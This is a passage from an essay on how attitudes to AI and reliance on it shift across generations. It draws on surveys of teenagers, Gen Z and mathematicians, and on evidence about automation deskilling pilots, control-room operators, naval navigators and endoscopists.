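People under 30, the heaviest users of chatbots, are thus also among the most pessimistic about them. In every age group more people expect harm to society than benefit, but the ratio is more than three to one among under-30s and a little over two to one in the other groups.

The over-65s are no more optimistic about AI's effect on society than the under-30s. They are 13 points less likely to expect harm and 13 points more likely to say they are not sure, so the difference comes almost entirely from older people having no opinion rather than a negative one. Excluding those who are unsure, 52% of the under-30s and 44% of the over-65s expect harm to society, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. On the personal question, it narrows from 9 points to 3. Views on the pace of AI also differ little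 by age, with between 61% and 65% of every group considering it too fast.

Suppose now that every cohort kept its 2026 answers for life, and that each year's new adults resembled today's under-30s. Turnover would at first move the national figures by about this much each year:

use of chatbots: 0.015 × (66% − 23%) = +0.6 points

expecting harm to society: 0.015 × (48% − 35%) = +0.2 points

expecting benefit to society: 0.015 × (14% − 15%) = almost 0

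Over about half a century, chatbot use would rise from 49% to 66% of adults, and the share expecting harm would rise from 40% to 48%. The public would become both more reliant on chatbots and warier of them, mainly because people who were unsure had died.

That runs against the common assumption that new technology becomes accepted as doubters die and people who take it for granted replace them. The assumption could still turn out right, but only if young people change their minds or later generations think differently.

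### Teenagers are more hopeful

There is some evidence that the next people to reach adulthood think differently. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over 20 years and 26% expected a negative one. The teenagers were more hopeful about their own lives, with 36% expecting a positive effect and 15% a negative one.

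These figures reverse the projection. If new adults kept the teenagers' views, with 26% expecting harm to society, they would be less wary than the over-65s they replaced, and turnover would lower the national figure by slightly more than a tenth of a point a year. The projected direction of change in opinion about AI therefore depends on whether new adults are assumed to think like 16-year-olds or 25-year-olds.

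Pew recruited the teenagers through their parents and surveyed them four or five months before the adults, so the two surveys are not perfectly comparable. But those differences do not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 26% and 48%. Either people come to view AI less favorably as they leave school, or those who first used chatbots at 12 will continue to view them more favorably than those who first used them at 22.

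The teenagers of 2025 will be 19 to 23 by the autumn of 2031. If they are still hopeful about AI then, their hope will look like a cohort difference. If they have become less hopeful, the cause could be their age or whatever AI has done in the meantime, and the surveys alone will not show which.

### Why young adults are wary

The polling company Gallup surveys Gen Z Americans (aged 14 to 29 in 2026) every year. Its senior education researcher, Zach Hrynowski, told Axios (*Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026) that rising anger about AI may come from worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and pointed out that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. On this account, someone in mid-career can play with AI without feeling threatened by it.

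This fits the contrast between teenagers and young adults better than the other explanations do. It also fits young workers' answers. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 48% of Gen Z workers think the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 15% think the benefits outweigh the risks.

Worry about their own careers can't fully explain young adults' negative views of AI. If it were their main concern, one would expect them to be at least as negative about AI's effect on themselves as about its effect on society, but they are 11 points less negative about its effect on themselves. Teenagers who expect AI to harm society mention overreliance on it more often than jobs.

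Young adults' greater knowledge of chatbots probably doesn't explain why they are warier. Two-thirds of them have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of over-65s. But 30- to 49-year-olds are also more likely to have heard a lot than 50- to 64-year-olds (52% against 35%), and nearly the same share of each group has negative expectations for society (39% and 38%).

Within Gen Z, the people who use AI most are the least hostile to it. Gallup found that 18% of daily users said AI made them angry, against 59% of those who never use it. Anger may be why the second group stays away, so this doesn't prove that using AI makes people less angry. Familiarity seems to explain why fewer young people answer "not sure", but it does much less to explain why the opinions they form are negative.

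Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports another possible explanation from Hrynowski. Many of Gallup's respondents came of age as the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, was calling for warnings about social media, and they may have applied that lesson to AI. This would be a cohort effect of the kind Mannheim described. But today's teenagers are more hopeful about AI than people in their twenties, even though they heard the same warnings at a younger age and nearly half of them think social media harms people their age.

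*Age.* Young adults might be gloomier than older people about the future in general, and become less so as they settle into jobs and families. A single survey cannot rule this out. The jump between 17 and the twenties is evidence against gloom declining smoothly throughout life, but it is compatible with a temporary period of gloom that starts when people leave school.

The work explanation is the strongest, and it matters for turnover because it ties young adults' wariness largely to their stage of life and the state of the job market. A 25-year-old who is angry about entry-level jobs may be much less angry at 40, with a career. If so, this wariness won't persist as these adults age, and the projection of 48% has little support. All of these surveys are American, and young adults in a country with better prospects for graduates could see things differently.

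### A year of souring

Gallup's 2026 survey questioned 1,572 members of Gen Z in February and March for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Because Gallup defines Gen Z by year of birth, the survey follows one cohort as it grows older. (Even if it had followed a fixed range of ages, only one birth year in 16 would have changed in a year, which could have moved a result by 6 points at the very most.)

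The share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in that year. Hopefulness fell from 27% to 18%, anger rose from 22% to 31%, and anxiety stayed at about 40%. So the biggest recorded shift in young people's feelings about AI was toward disapproval and happened within a cohort over twelve months, while generational turnover would need decades to move opinion as far.

Their use of AI held steady as their enthusiasm fell. In 2026, 51% used it at least once a week, which Gallup considers statistically unchanged from the 47% reported a year earlier in Gallup (2025). Daily users also became less enthusiastic, and the share who were excited fell 18 points in a year to 44%. But daily users did not become noticeably angrier or more anxious, so the rise in anger must have come mostly from people who use AI less often or not at all.

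These feelings may not last. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in adults' answers fade, and Gallup's two surveys were only a year apart and had different respondents, so they can't show whether the change is lasting or temporary. But what people were judging had changed between the surveys, which is one of the circumstances in which Kiley and Vaisey found that new answers tend to last.

Young people seem to keep using AI partly because they think they will have to. The share of Gen Z school pupils who expect to need it in college or other further study rose from 47% to 52%, and 48% expect to need it at work. A boy in Pew's survey of teenagers thought everyone would have to learn to use AI "or they'll be left behind". Similar reasoning keeps students on Instagram, though schools and employers set many of the rules for using AI.

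### Is it acceptable to let AI do the thinking?

People can expect AI to harm society without thinking it wrong to depend on it. Someone might not mind being unable to write without help, for example, and still fear job losses or propaganda. Neither Pew nor Gallup asks directly whether it is acceptable for people to rely on AI to think for them, but several of their questions are close to that one.

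Four in five Gen Z respondents told Gallup that AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning harder in the future, and 34% thought this very likely. More expected AI to hurt their critical thinking (42%) than to help it, and 38% expected it to hurt their creativity. The share who agreed that AI could help them work faster fell by 10 points to 56%. A much smaller share of younger Gen Z respondents than of older ones thought AI very likely to make learning harder, which is consistent with the more hopeful answers of the teenagers Pew surveyed.

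Pew asked adults a similar question about how chatbots were already affecting them. Among under-30s, 25% said that using chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said it hurt. The figures were 27% and 14% for people aged 30 to 49, and 10% and 2% for over-65s. Age made little difference to the answers about productivity or relationships, so young adults stand out mainly for reporting harm to a mental ability. They may be right, or they may worry more because they are still building their abilities. Experiments that compare what people can do with and without AI could test whether such fears are justified, but an opinion survey can't.

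Some teenagers also raise concerns about dependence without being prompted. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers to explain their expectations of AI in their own words. Of those who expected it to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, the most common reason. One girl wrote that people would stop being creative because they "won't see a need for it anymore". Only a quarter of teenagers expected harm, so those who gave this reason make up about 9% of all teenagers surveyed.

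When Gallup asked Gen Z workers whose work they would trust, 69% chose work done without AI, 28% chose work done with AI's help, and almost none chose work done by AI alone. This is perhaps the closest thing to a direct measure of their views on delegating to AI. Many of these workers use AI every week, yet they would presumably think less of a colleague's report if they knew it had been produced the way they produce some of their own. Each of them therefore has a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

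Some people do seem to keep quiet about using chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. Just over half of teenagers had used one for schoolwork, and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. 59% of teenagers said that students at their school cheated with AI at least somewhat often, and 76% of those who used chatbots for schoolwork said so.

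If pupils believe that most of their classmates cheat with AI, disapproval will do little to deter them. Because pupils hide the cheating from their parents, parents underestimate how common it is and have less reason to reconsider their objections. Suspicion among classmates may lead pupils to overestimate it and come to regard it as normal.

### Mathematicians

Research mathematicians are a test case for how fast established adults can change, because they have long training and strong views about what counts as understanding, and few have employers who can order them to use a particular tool. They also leave a public record, since most post their papers online before publication and some include a statement about AI.

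Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That month, 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI.

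If a mathematician's career lasts 40 years, retirement and recruitment replace about 2.5% of the profession each year, or 1.5% between April and November. Almost all of the change must therefore have come from people who were already mathematicians in April.

A count of disclosures is not a count of users, however. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University in Belgium, read every new paper in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, for a week in the middle of September. As De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, reports, there were 152 of them:

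| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 56% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |

The 85 papers without a statement on AI use could still have involved a lot of it, and De Bie thinks the real share is higher than 35%. A good deal of use might also have gone unreported in April, in which case part of the steep rise since then is people admitting to what they already did. De Bie wrote to all the papers' authors, roughly 300 people, to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one. The publisher Springer told the editors of the journal on whose board De Bie sits that such statements would be compulsory by the end of the year, a kind of rule that raises the count even if nobody's habits change.

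Openly admitting to AI use is itself a change in norms, though. In the spring, an author might have been embarrassed to credit a chatbot with a lemma, but by autumn a third of the field was admitting to AI use. De Bie advises even those who used no AI to say so, because use is becoming the norm "whether we like it or not". None of these counts separates younger authors from older ones, so junior members of research teams may be doing most of the prompting.

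Mathematicians' approval of AI has not kept pace with their use of it. In September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, signed a declaration against the way technology companies were treating the field. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett describes growing alarm among mathematicians more widely. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for action on the problems AI creates for research. Mathematicians in their fifties, then, can combine heavy use with unease as readily as people in their twenties do.

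Young people also disagree with one another. In August 2026 a group of undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems for 40 hours. A graduate student there drafted an open letter asking them to suspend it, and most of the people who later negotiated with the organisers for the signatories were also graduate students. According to one organiser in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter and 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge.

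The two camps were only a few years apart in age, much like the romantic and liberal Germans in Mannheim's example. They differed more in their professional position, since a graduate student has already spent several years learning skills that AI may devalue. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions, and argue in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) that this group has the most at stake personally. The Caltech dispute ended in a compromise that a graduate student had suggested. Teams would look for new proofs of old results, some of which have long, hard-to-follow proofs, and some teams would then spend two months writing up their work with mentors.

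### Explaining the work on video

The organisers of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, faced the same issue in practice. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems, the area or the reasons for studying them. Such an author could not answer basic questions after a talk.

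The committee also feared receiving too many submissions. The two previous conferences had each drawn about 800, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or more if it did nothing. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers. Some of the growth may come from newcomers to the field, who can change a profession's habits without generational turnover or anyone changing their mind. The committee worried in particular that newcomers would not know the field's usual standards for holding back weaker papers.

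STOC responded by letting everyone use AI, including reviewers, and testing the authors instead. Every listed author must be human, use their own name and appear on at most five papers. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

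This resembles the compromise that schools reached over calculators, which pupils could use freely for some work but not in certain exams. It is less demanding, though, because a STOC author only has to explain a result that AI may have found, while a pupil in an exam without a calculator has to produce the answer. That could be enough for checking AI's work, since a person who can explain why each step of a proof holds is well placed to notice one that doesn't.

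It is less clear whether a recorded talk reveals that kind of understanding. An author can rehearse it or ask a chatbot to write the script, and nobody can interrupt with a question. The committee's 99 members would also need more than a combined 550 hours to watch every video once. The committee calls the new rules experiments and intends to keep those that work.

The people who wrote these rules trained before AI could do research in their field. They had to find proofs themselves, so they know what it is like to understand one. Mathematicians changed what they do within months, but so far they have kept the view that an author should understand the paper. A later committee whose members had always worked with AI might keep the video, or might not see why it was needed.

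### Who teaches the next cohort

Adults are deciding what part chatbots will play in the formative years of today's schoolchildren, and many American schools have quickly adopted rules that allow AI. Gallup found that 74% of Gen Z pupils said their school had rules about AI in 2026, up from 51% a year earlier. Among pupils at schools with rules, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork, for at least some teachers or assignments, rose from 55% to 65%. Together, these figures imply that about 48% of pupils attended a school that had rules and allowed AI, up from 28% the year before.

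Pupils appear to become more confident about using AI when their schools allow it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of pupils whose schools allowed AI felt prepared to use it after leaving school, compared with 32% of those whose schools did not. These figures do not measure how well pupils would manage without AI.

Children whose parents use AI often are much more likely to use it often themselves, and children of non-users mostly use it seldom or never. But parents also pass on their doubts. Of the pupils Gallup surveyed, 59% had talked about AI with their parents, and 79% of those, or nearly half of all those surveyed, had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. These parents grew up without AI. Children who have started school since ChatGPT's release may one day have the same conversation with their own children, but they will not remember school before chatbots.

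Some governments have decided to put AI into lessons. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which started in September 2025, aimed to give 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI tools and to train their teachers to use them. Beijing required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year from the same month. The 2025 guidelines from China's education ministry call for AI education from primary school onwards. Like the calculator compromise, they put basic skills first, barring primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own.

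Other limits come from outside schools. In September 2025 Italy passed a law requiring children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. Two months later the American company Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them. These rules protect children from unsuitable companions and from signing up without their parents' knowledge, but they do not stop a 15-year-old from having a chatbot write every essay, which is left to the teacher and the pupil.

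## Pilots and control-room operators

Chatbots are too new to show how decades of relying on a machine affect people's ability to notice its mistakes and take over from it. Chemical plants, power networks and airliners have used automatic control for much longer, and by the early 1980s psychologists were already worrying about the people who supervised it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known statement of the worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much of a plant as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the engineer could not automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. So the operator keeps the hard parts of the job but loses the easy parts and the daily practice they gave.

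An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. After years of only watching the process, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. That operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. When operators controlled plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to step in during an emergency has no time to do this.

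Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator can't check those decisions as they happen, only judge whether they look acceptable.

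### A claim about cohorts

Most of this concerns individuals who get out of practice, but Bainbridge also reported a concern about later generations. The people who monitored automated plants at the time had once run them by hand. The concern was that the plants were "riding on their skills", and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

A refresher course may restore a former manual operator's lost skills, but a successor who has only ever watched the screens never learned them. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could make up for this, because people understand and remember little of what they are taught about a process unless they also practise controlling it.

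The two losses also show up at different times. Suppose a plant with 40 operators switched to automatic control in 1980, and each year one operator retires after 40 years' service and is replaced. In 1990, 30 of the 40 would still be people who had run the plant by hand, so ten years of safe operation would be little evidence of how it would fare without them. The last of them would leave in 2020. Even if no operator ever forgot anything, the average manual skill in the control room would fall every year until then. This is cohort replacement in the strict sense, except that an ability changes instead of an opinion.

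Aviation is a good place to test the claim because nearly everyone who was flying airliners in 1983 has retired. But pilots can't be cleanly divided into those trained before automation and those trained after it. Bender and colleagues (2025), who interviewed young trainee pilots about their experience of automation, date the first autopilot to 1912. Since then, automation has taken over more of the job in stages, from holding a heading to navigating the whole route.

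### What airline pilots forget

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying in and out of an airport that most of them did not know, with varying amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but was told not to point out problems or give advice.

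The researchers first took away the autopilot, then also the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer. In another part of the test, they took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next on the route. Finally, they secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument faults and then introduced such faults.

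| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Staying lined up with the runway by hand, without guidance | 1 of 16 |
| Tuning a radio navigation beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon an approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Staying clear of a stall when every airspeed display was wrong | 15 of 16 |

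The 16 pilots had mostly kept their physical skills of scanning the instruments and handling the controls, although only two of them ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. In one of the hand-flown conditions, however, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets while climbing away from an abandoned approach.

Pilots' thinking skills had declined more than their manual skills. They could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation exercise without an error. With the faulty instruments, almost all of them said aloud that something was wrong, but about a third did not check the working altimeters or heading indicators elsewhere in the cockpit. A 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months had also found that they retained manual skills better than procedures.

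Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to get clear of the stall. Casner and colleagues suggest that thinking skills last if pilots follow along while the computer navigates, and decay if they think about something else. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because weaker pilots daydream more. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had avoided automation, so pilots may have had some of these weaknesses before the flight management computer existed.

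All 16 pilots had practised flying by hand extensively when they first trained, so the experiment tests what automation does to people who once had the skill, like Bainbridge's former manual operators. It doesn't show what would happen to people who never had it. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding about physical skills might not hold if future training put less emphasis on those skills.

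Pilots who once had manual flying skills seem to recover them quickly. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites a 2011 thesis for the claim that pilots can regain up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. People learning to fly for the first time progress far more slowly.

### Air France 447

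On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority BEA, is often read as a warning about pilots who could no longer fly by hand. The details partly fit Bainbridge's argument but also complicate it.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall, where the nose is too high relative to the airflow for the wings to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The captain was on his break, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the aircraft was leaving the range of conditions in which it could fly. A stall warning sounded continuously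 for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the speed displays had been wrong for at most about a minute before the stall.

The co-pilot flying the plane was 32, and the other co-pilot was 37. Both had gone from flight school to the highly automated Airbus A320, their first airliner. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. BEA concluded that training did not make up for the absence of manual flying at that height or for "the lack of experience on conventional aeroplanes". In a conventional aeroplane, a pilot who slows towards a stall has to keep pulling harder on the controls, and so feels the stall coming. The A330 in its degraded mode gave no such feedback. A young pilot who has flown only automated airliners and does not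 recognise a stall looks much like the later generation Bainbridge had in mind.

The captain did not recognise the stall either. He was 58, had held a licence since 1974, and had flown more than a dozen types of propeller aircraft and the Caravelle, a jet from the 1950s. While qualifying on the Airbus A300 in 1990, he had done a simulator exercise on stalls at 33,000 feet. His failure isn't a fair test of his skills, because he came back about a minute and a half after the trouble started, when the situation was confusing and the aircraft was probably past saving. But the accident can't be blamed on the co-pilots' age alone.

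The cockpit design also misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning restarted. BEA thought other crews might well have ignored the first stall warnings too. When Casner and colleagues gave their much more experienced pilots false airspeeds, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Unlike the Air France co-pilot, 14 of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose.

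### Practice, seniority and year of training

A direct test of the cohort claim would compare pilots who trained before heavy automation with pilots who trained after it, all with the same amount of recent practice. The closest studies group pilots by how much they use automation or how often they fly by hand. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (*Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, 2006) had an instructor rate 110 experienced pilots in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Those who were more likely to use automated modes in their own aircraft were worse at cross-checking instruments and flying by hand. They may have used automation because they were already worse at these skills.

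*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots rather than volunteers. Each flew an approach by hand without guidance. According to RASG-PA, short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, did better than long-haul pilots. Among the long-haul pilots, total experience beyond 2,000 or 3,000 hours seemed to matter less than daily practice and the time since flight school. This suggests that pilots lose skill without practice, which is a change within cohorts. If training in the automated era were the main problem, one would not expect recent flight-school training to help. But trainees still learn on small aircraft that they fly by hand, so even the youngest pilots in such studies acquired some manual skill before automation did most of their flying.

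The concern is that newer pilots may never build on that start. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a small survey of airline training managers, some of whom said that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones do. One reason is fear of the airlines' automatic flight-data monitoring, since a pilot who flies slightly less precisely than the autopilot may trigger an alert. Junior pilots leave the autopilot on even on clear days, when more confident senior pilots switch it off, although the junior pilots need the practice more. If this pattern is common, it would gradually produce the cohort gap that Bainbridge predicted, even though every pilot starts out flying by hand.

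Senior pilots can also struggle with manual flying. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, described asking a senior instructor and examiner to fly a modern airliner straight and level with the automation off, which he struggled to do. This matters beyond his own flying because instructors and examiners decide what counts as good enough for other pilots.

### Rules on flying by hand

Pilots at three large airlines fly by hand for less than five minutes of the average flight, according to data cited by RASG-PA. Regulators have responded mostly by encouraging more manual flying. In the United States, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. It discourages fixed quotas unless there is evidence for them. It also recommends including surprises in simulator sessions, because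 pilots who repeat the same well-known exercises can pass them without being much good at anything else.

This advice is not binding, but US airlines must train their pilots in simulators to recover from stalls and to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed information, the failure that started the Air France accident.

The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) accepts that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual flying skills, but it wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA's caution is reasonable, because practice on a real flight gives up some of the safety that automation provides that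 day for skill the pilot may not need until years later, if ever, and the passengers who bear the risk are mostly not the ones who would benefit.

### The fall in accidents

The obvious objection to Bainbridge is that flying has become much safer. If each generation of pilots were less able to take over from the automation, one might expect to see it in the accident record. RASG-PA calls it "undeniable" that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, citing an Airbus analysis that compares successive generations of aircraft from 1958 to 2022. EASA also credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement.

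It need not show, because the accident rate combines two things:

accidents = accidents from routine errors + (emergencies that need hand-flying × share the crew fails to rescue)

Suppose that in every million flights an old fleet had 8 accidents from routine errors, plus 20 emergencies of which crews failed to rescue 10%, making 10 accidents in total. Automation then cuts the accidents from routine errors to 1, but crews now fail in 20% of the 20 emergencies, making 5 in total. In this invented example, the accident rate halves while crews become much worse at rescuing an aircraft. You can't tell from the accident rate alone whether crews' skills declined or held up. A record of how crews coped each time they had to take over would help.

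Before the Air France 447 accident, other crews had lost their airspeed displays in cruise. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that these crews repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure and tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Their flights stayed roughly on course anyway. The airline, Airbus and the regulators were reassured that a procedure existed, and nothing in the accident statistics suggested that it wasn't working.

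Better aircraft explain only part of the safety record, because airlines also found other ways to provide what pilots once got from daily practice. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, pass repeated checks throughout their careers, and fly in pairs so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Bainbridge recommended much of this. She proposed either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or regular simulator practice, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training because their operators would so rarely have to step in. The safety record refutes the claim that automation would make flying more dangerous overall, but it is weak evidence against Bainbridge's own argument because the industry spent heavily on her remedy.

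The substitutes also have limits. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. BEA observed that crews usually know roughly what a simulator session will contain, so they never practise being startled. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose airlines gave them practice with puzzling instruments handled the faulty ones no better than the other pilots did. Two pilots can also confuse each other, as the two Air France co-pilots did.

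They also last only as long as somebody pays for them. In November 2022, on the day the FAA published its advice on manual flying, EASA asked the UN's aviation agency to start preparing standards for single-pilot airliners, according to AVweb's *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*. FLYING's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* reports that the main US pilots' union opposes the idea. The union has jobs to protect, but the second pilot is also one of the safeguards behind the record that makes the change look safe. Few other occupations have comparable safeguards. Doctors and accountants who work with AI, for example, do not usually have to show an examiner twice a year what they can do without it.

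### Navigating by the stars

Pilots still learn to fly by hand, even though they later stop doing it. The US Navy, by contrast, stopped teaching celestial navigation for a time. In celestial navigation, a sailor measures the angles of stars with a sextant and uses them to calculate the ship's position.

The Naval Academy, which trains officers at Annapolis, had taught celestial navigation for more than a century. The Associated Press's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the academy cut the full course in 1998, after a review judged it outdated. Some lessons continued for a few years. Arneson (2015) writes in the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course*, that the academy stopped teaching the subject in 2006, the same year the Navy stopped training people in the fleet. The Navy's training programme at civilian universities had dropped it in 2000.

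The U.S. Navy had sound reasons to stop teaching celestial navigation. GPS can fix a ship's position to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant can fix it to within about a mile and a half. Officers also had to learn a complicated new electronic chart system, and in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), the admiral in charge of training said "we don't have infinite training time available". Retired sailors protested, but students were relieved because they found the calculations painful.

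The Navy brought back celestial navigation because it had begun to worry about losing GPS. An enemy could jam or hack the signal, or shoot down the satellites. It resumed training ships' navigators in 2011 and teaching the subject at the academy in 2015. By then the electronic systems had also become easier to use, which freed some time for the fundamentals.

The reinstated training in celestial navigation was much less extensive than the original. Academy students got three hours of theory within a broader course and, according to the magazine Ocean Navigator, did not learn to use a sextant. Serving officers at the Navy's school in Newport got 26 hours, including sextant practice. When an instructor at the academy asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position from the stars, one student half-raised her hand and another hesitated.

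Finding teachers was easier than it might have been because the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors gave the Naval Academy materials to rebuild its course. The Navy also still had mid-career officers who had learned the subject. Ryan Rogers, who helped run the Naval Academy's navigation department, had spent two weeks studying the stars in 2004, though he had never needed a sextant at sea. A foundation meant to keep former teachers available had disbanded in 2002. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had set it up in the early 1980s to keep in touch with everyone who had taught the subject, in case the country needed them in an emergency, and it had more than 500 members at its peak. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway, then 88, told Associated Press.

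The Navy resumed celestial navigation lessons within a single working lifetime. A 22-year-old who took the last full course in 1998 was only 39 when they restarted. Celestial navigation is also unusually easy to revive, because the method is centuries old and fully written down, and students can check their answers against GPS. After a forty-year gap, no serving officer would have remembered the old course. The Navy could still have relearned the calculations from a textbook, but a skill that depends more on judgement, and that people learn mainly by working beside someone who has it, would have been much harder to recover.

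## Learning a skill with AI at hand

Like the naval officers who trained while celestial navigation was off the syllabus, students who rely on AI may never learn a skill that their elders have. Experienced doctors who rely on it may only get rusty. Never learning a skill, unlike getting rusty, becomes more widespread as younger generations replace older ones.

### Experienced doctors

A 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. The study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

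Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without them.

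But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

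Detection in the second period was only 25.3% even with AI switched on. If the doctors had merely become careless without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before it was introduced. The shortfall could be chance, but it suggests that the patients or the workload explain part of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, arguing that trials in which AI appears to raise detection may partly be measuring how much worse doctors have become without it.

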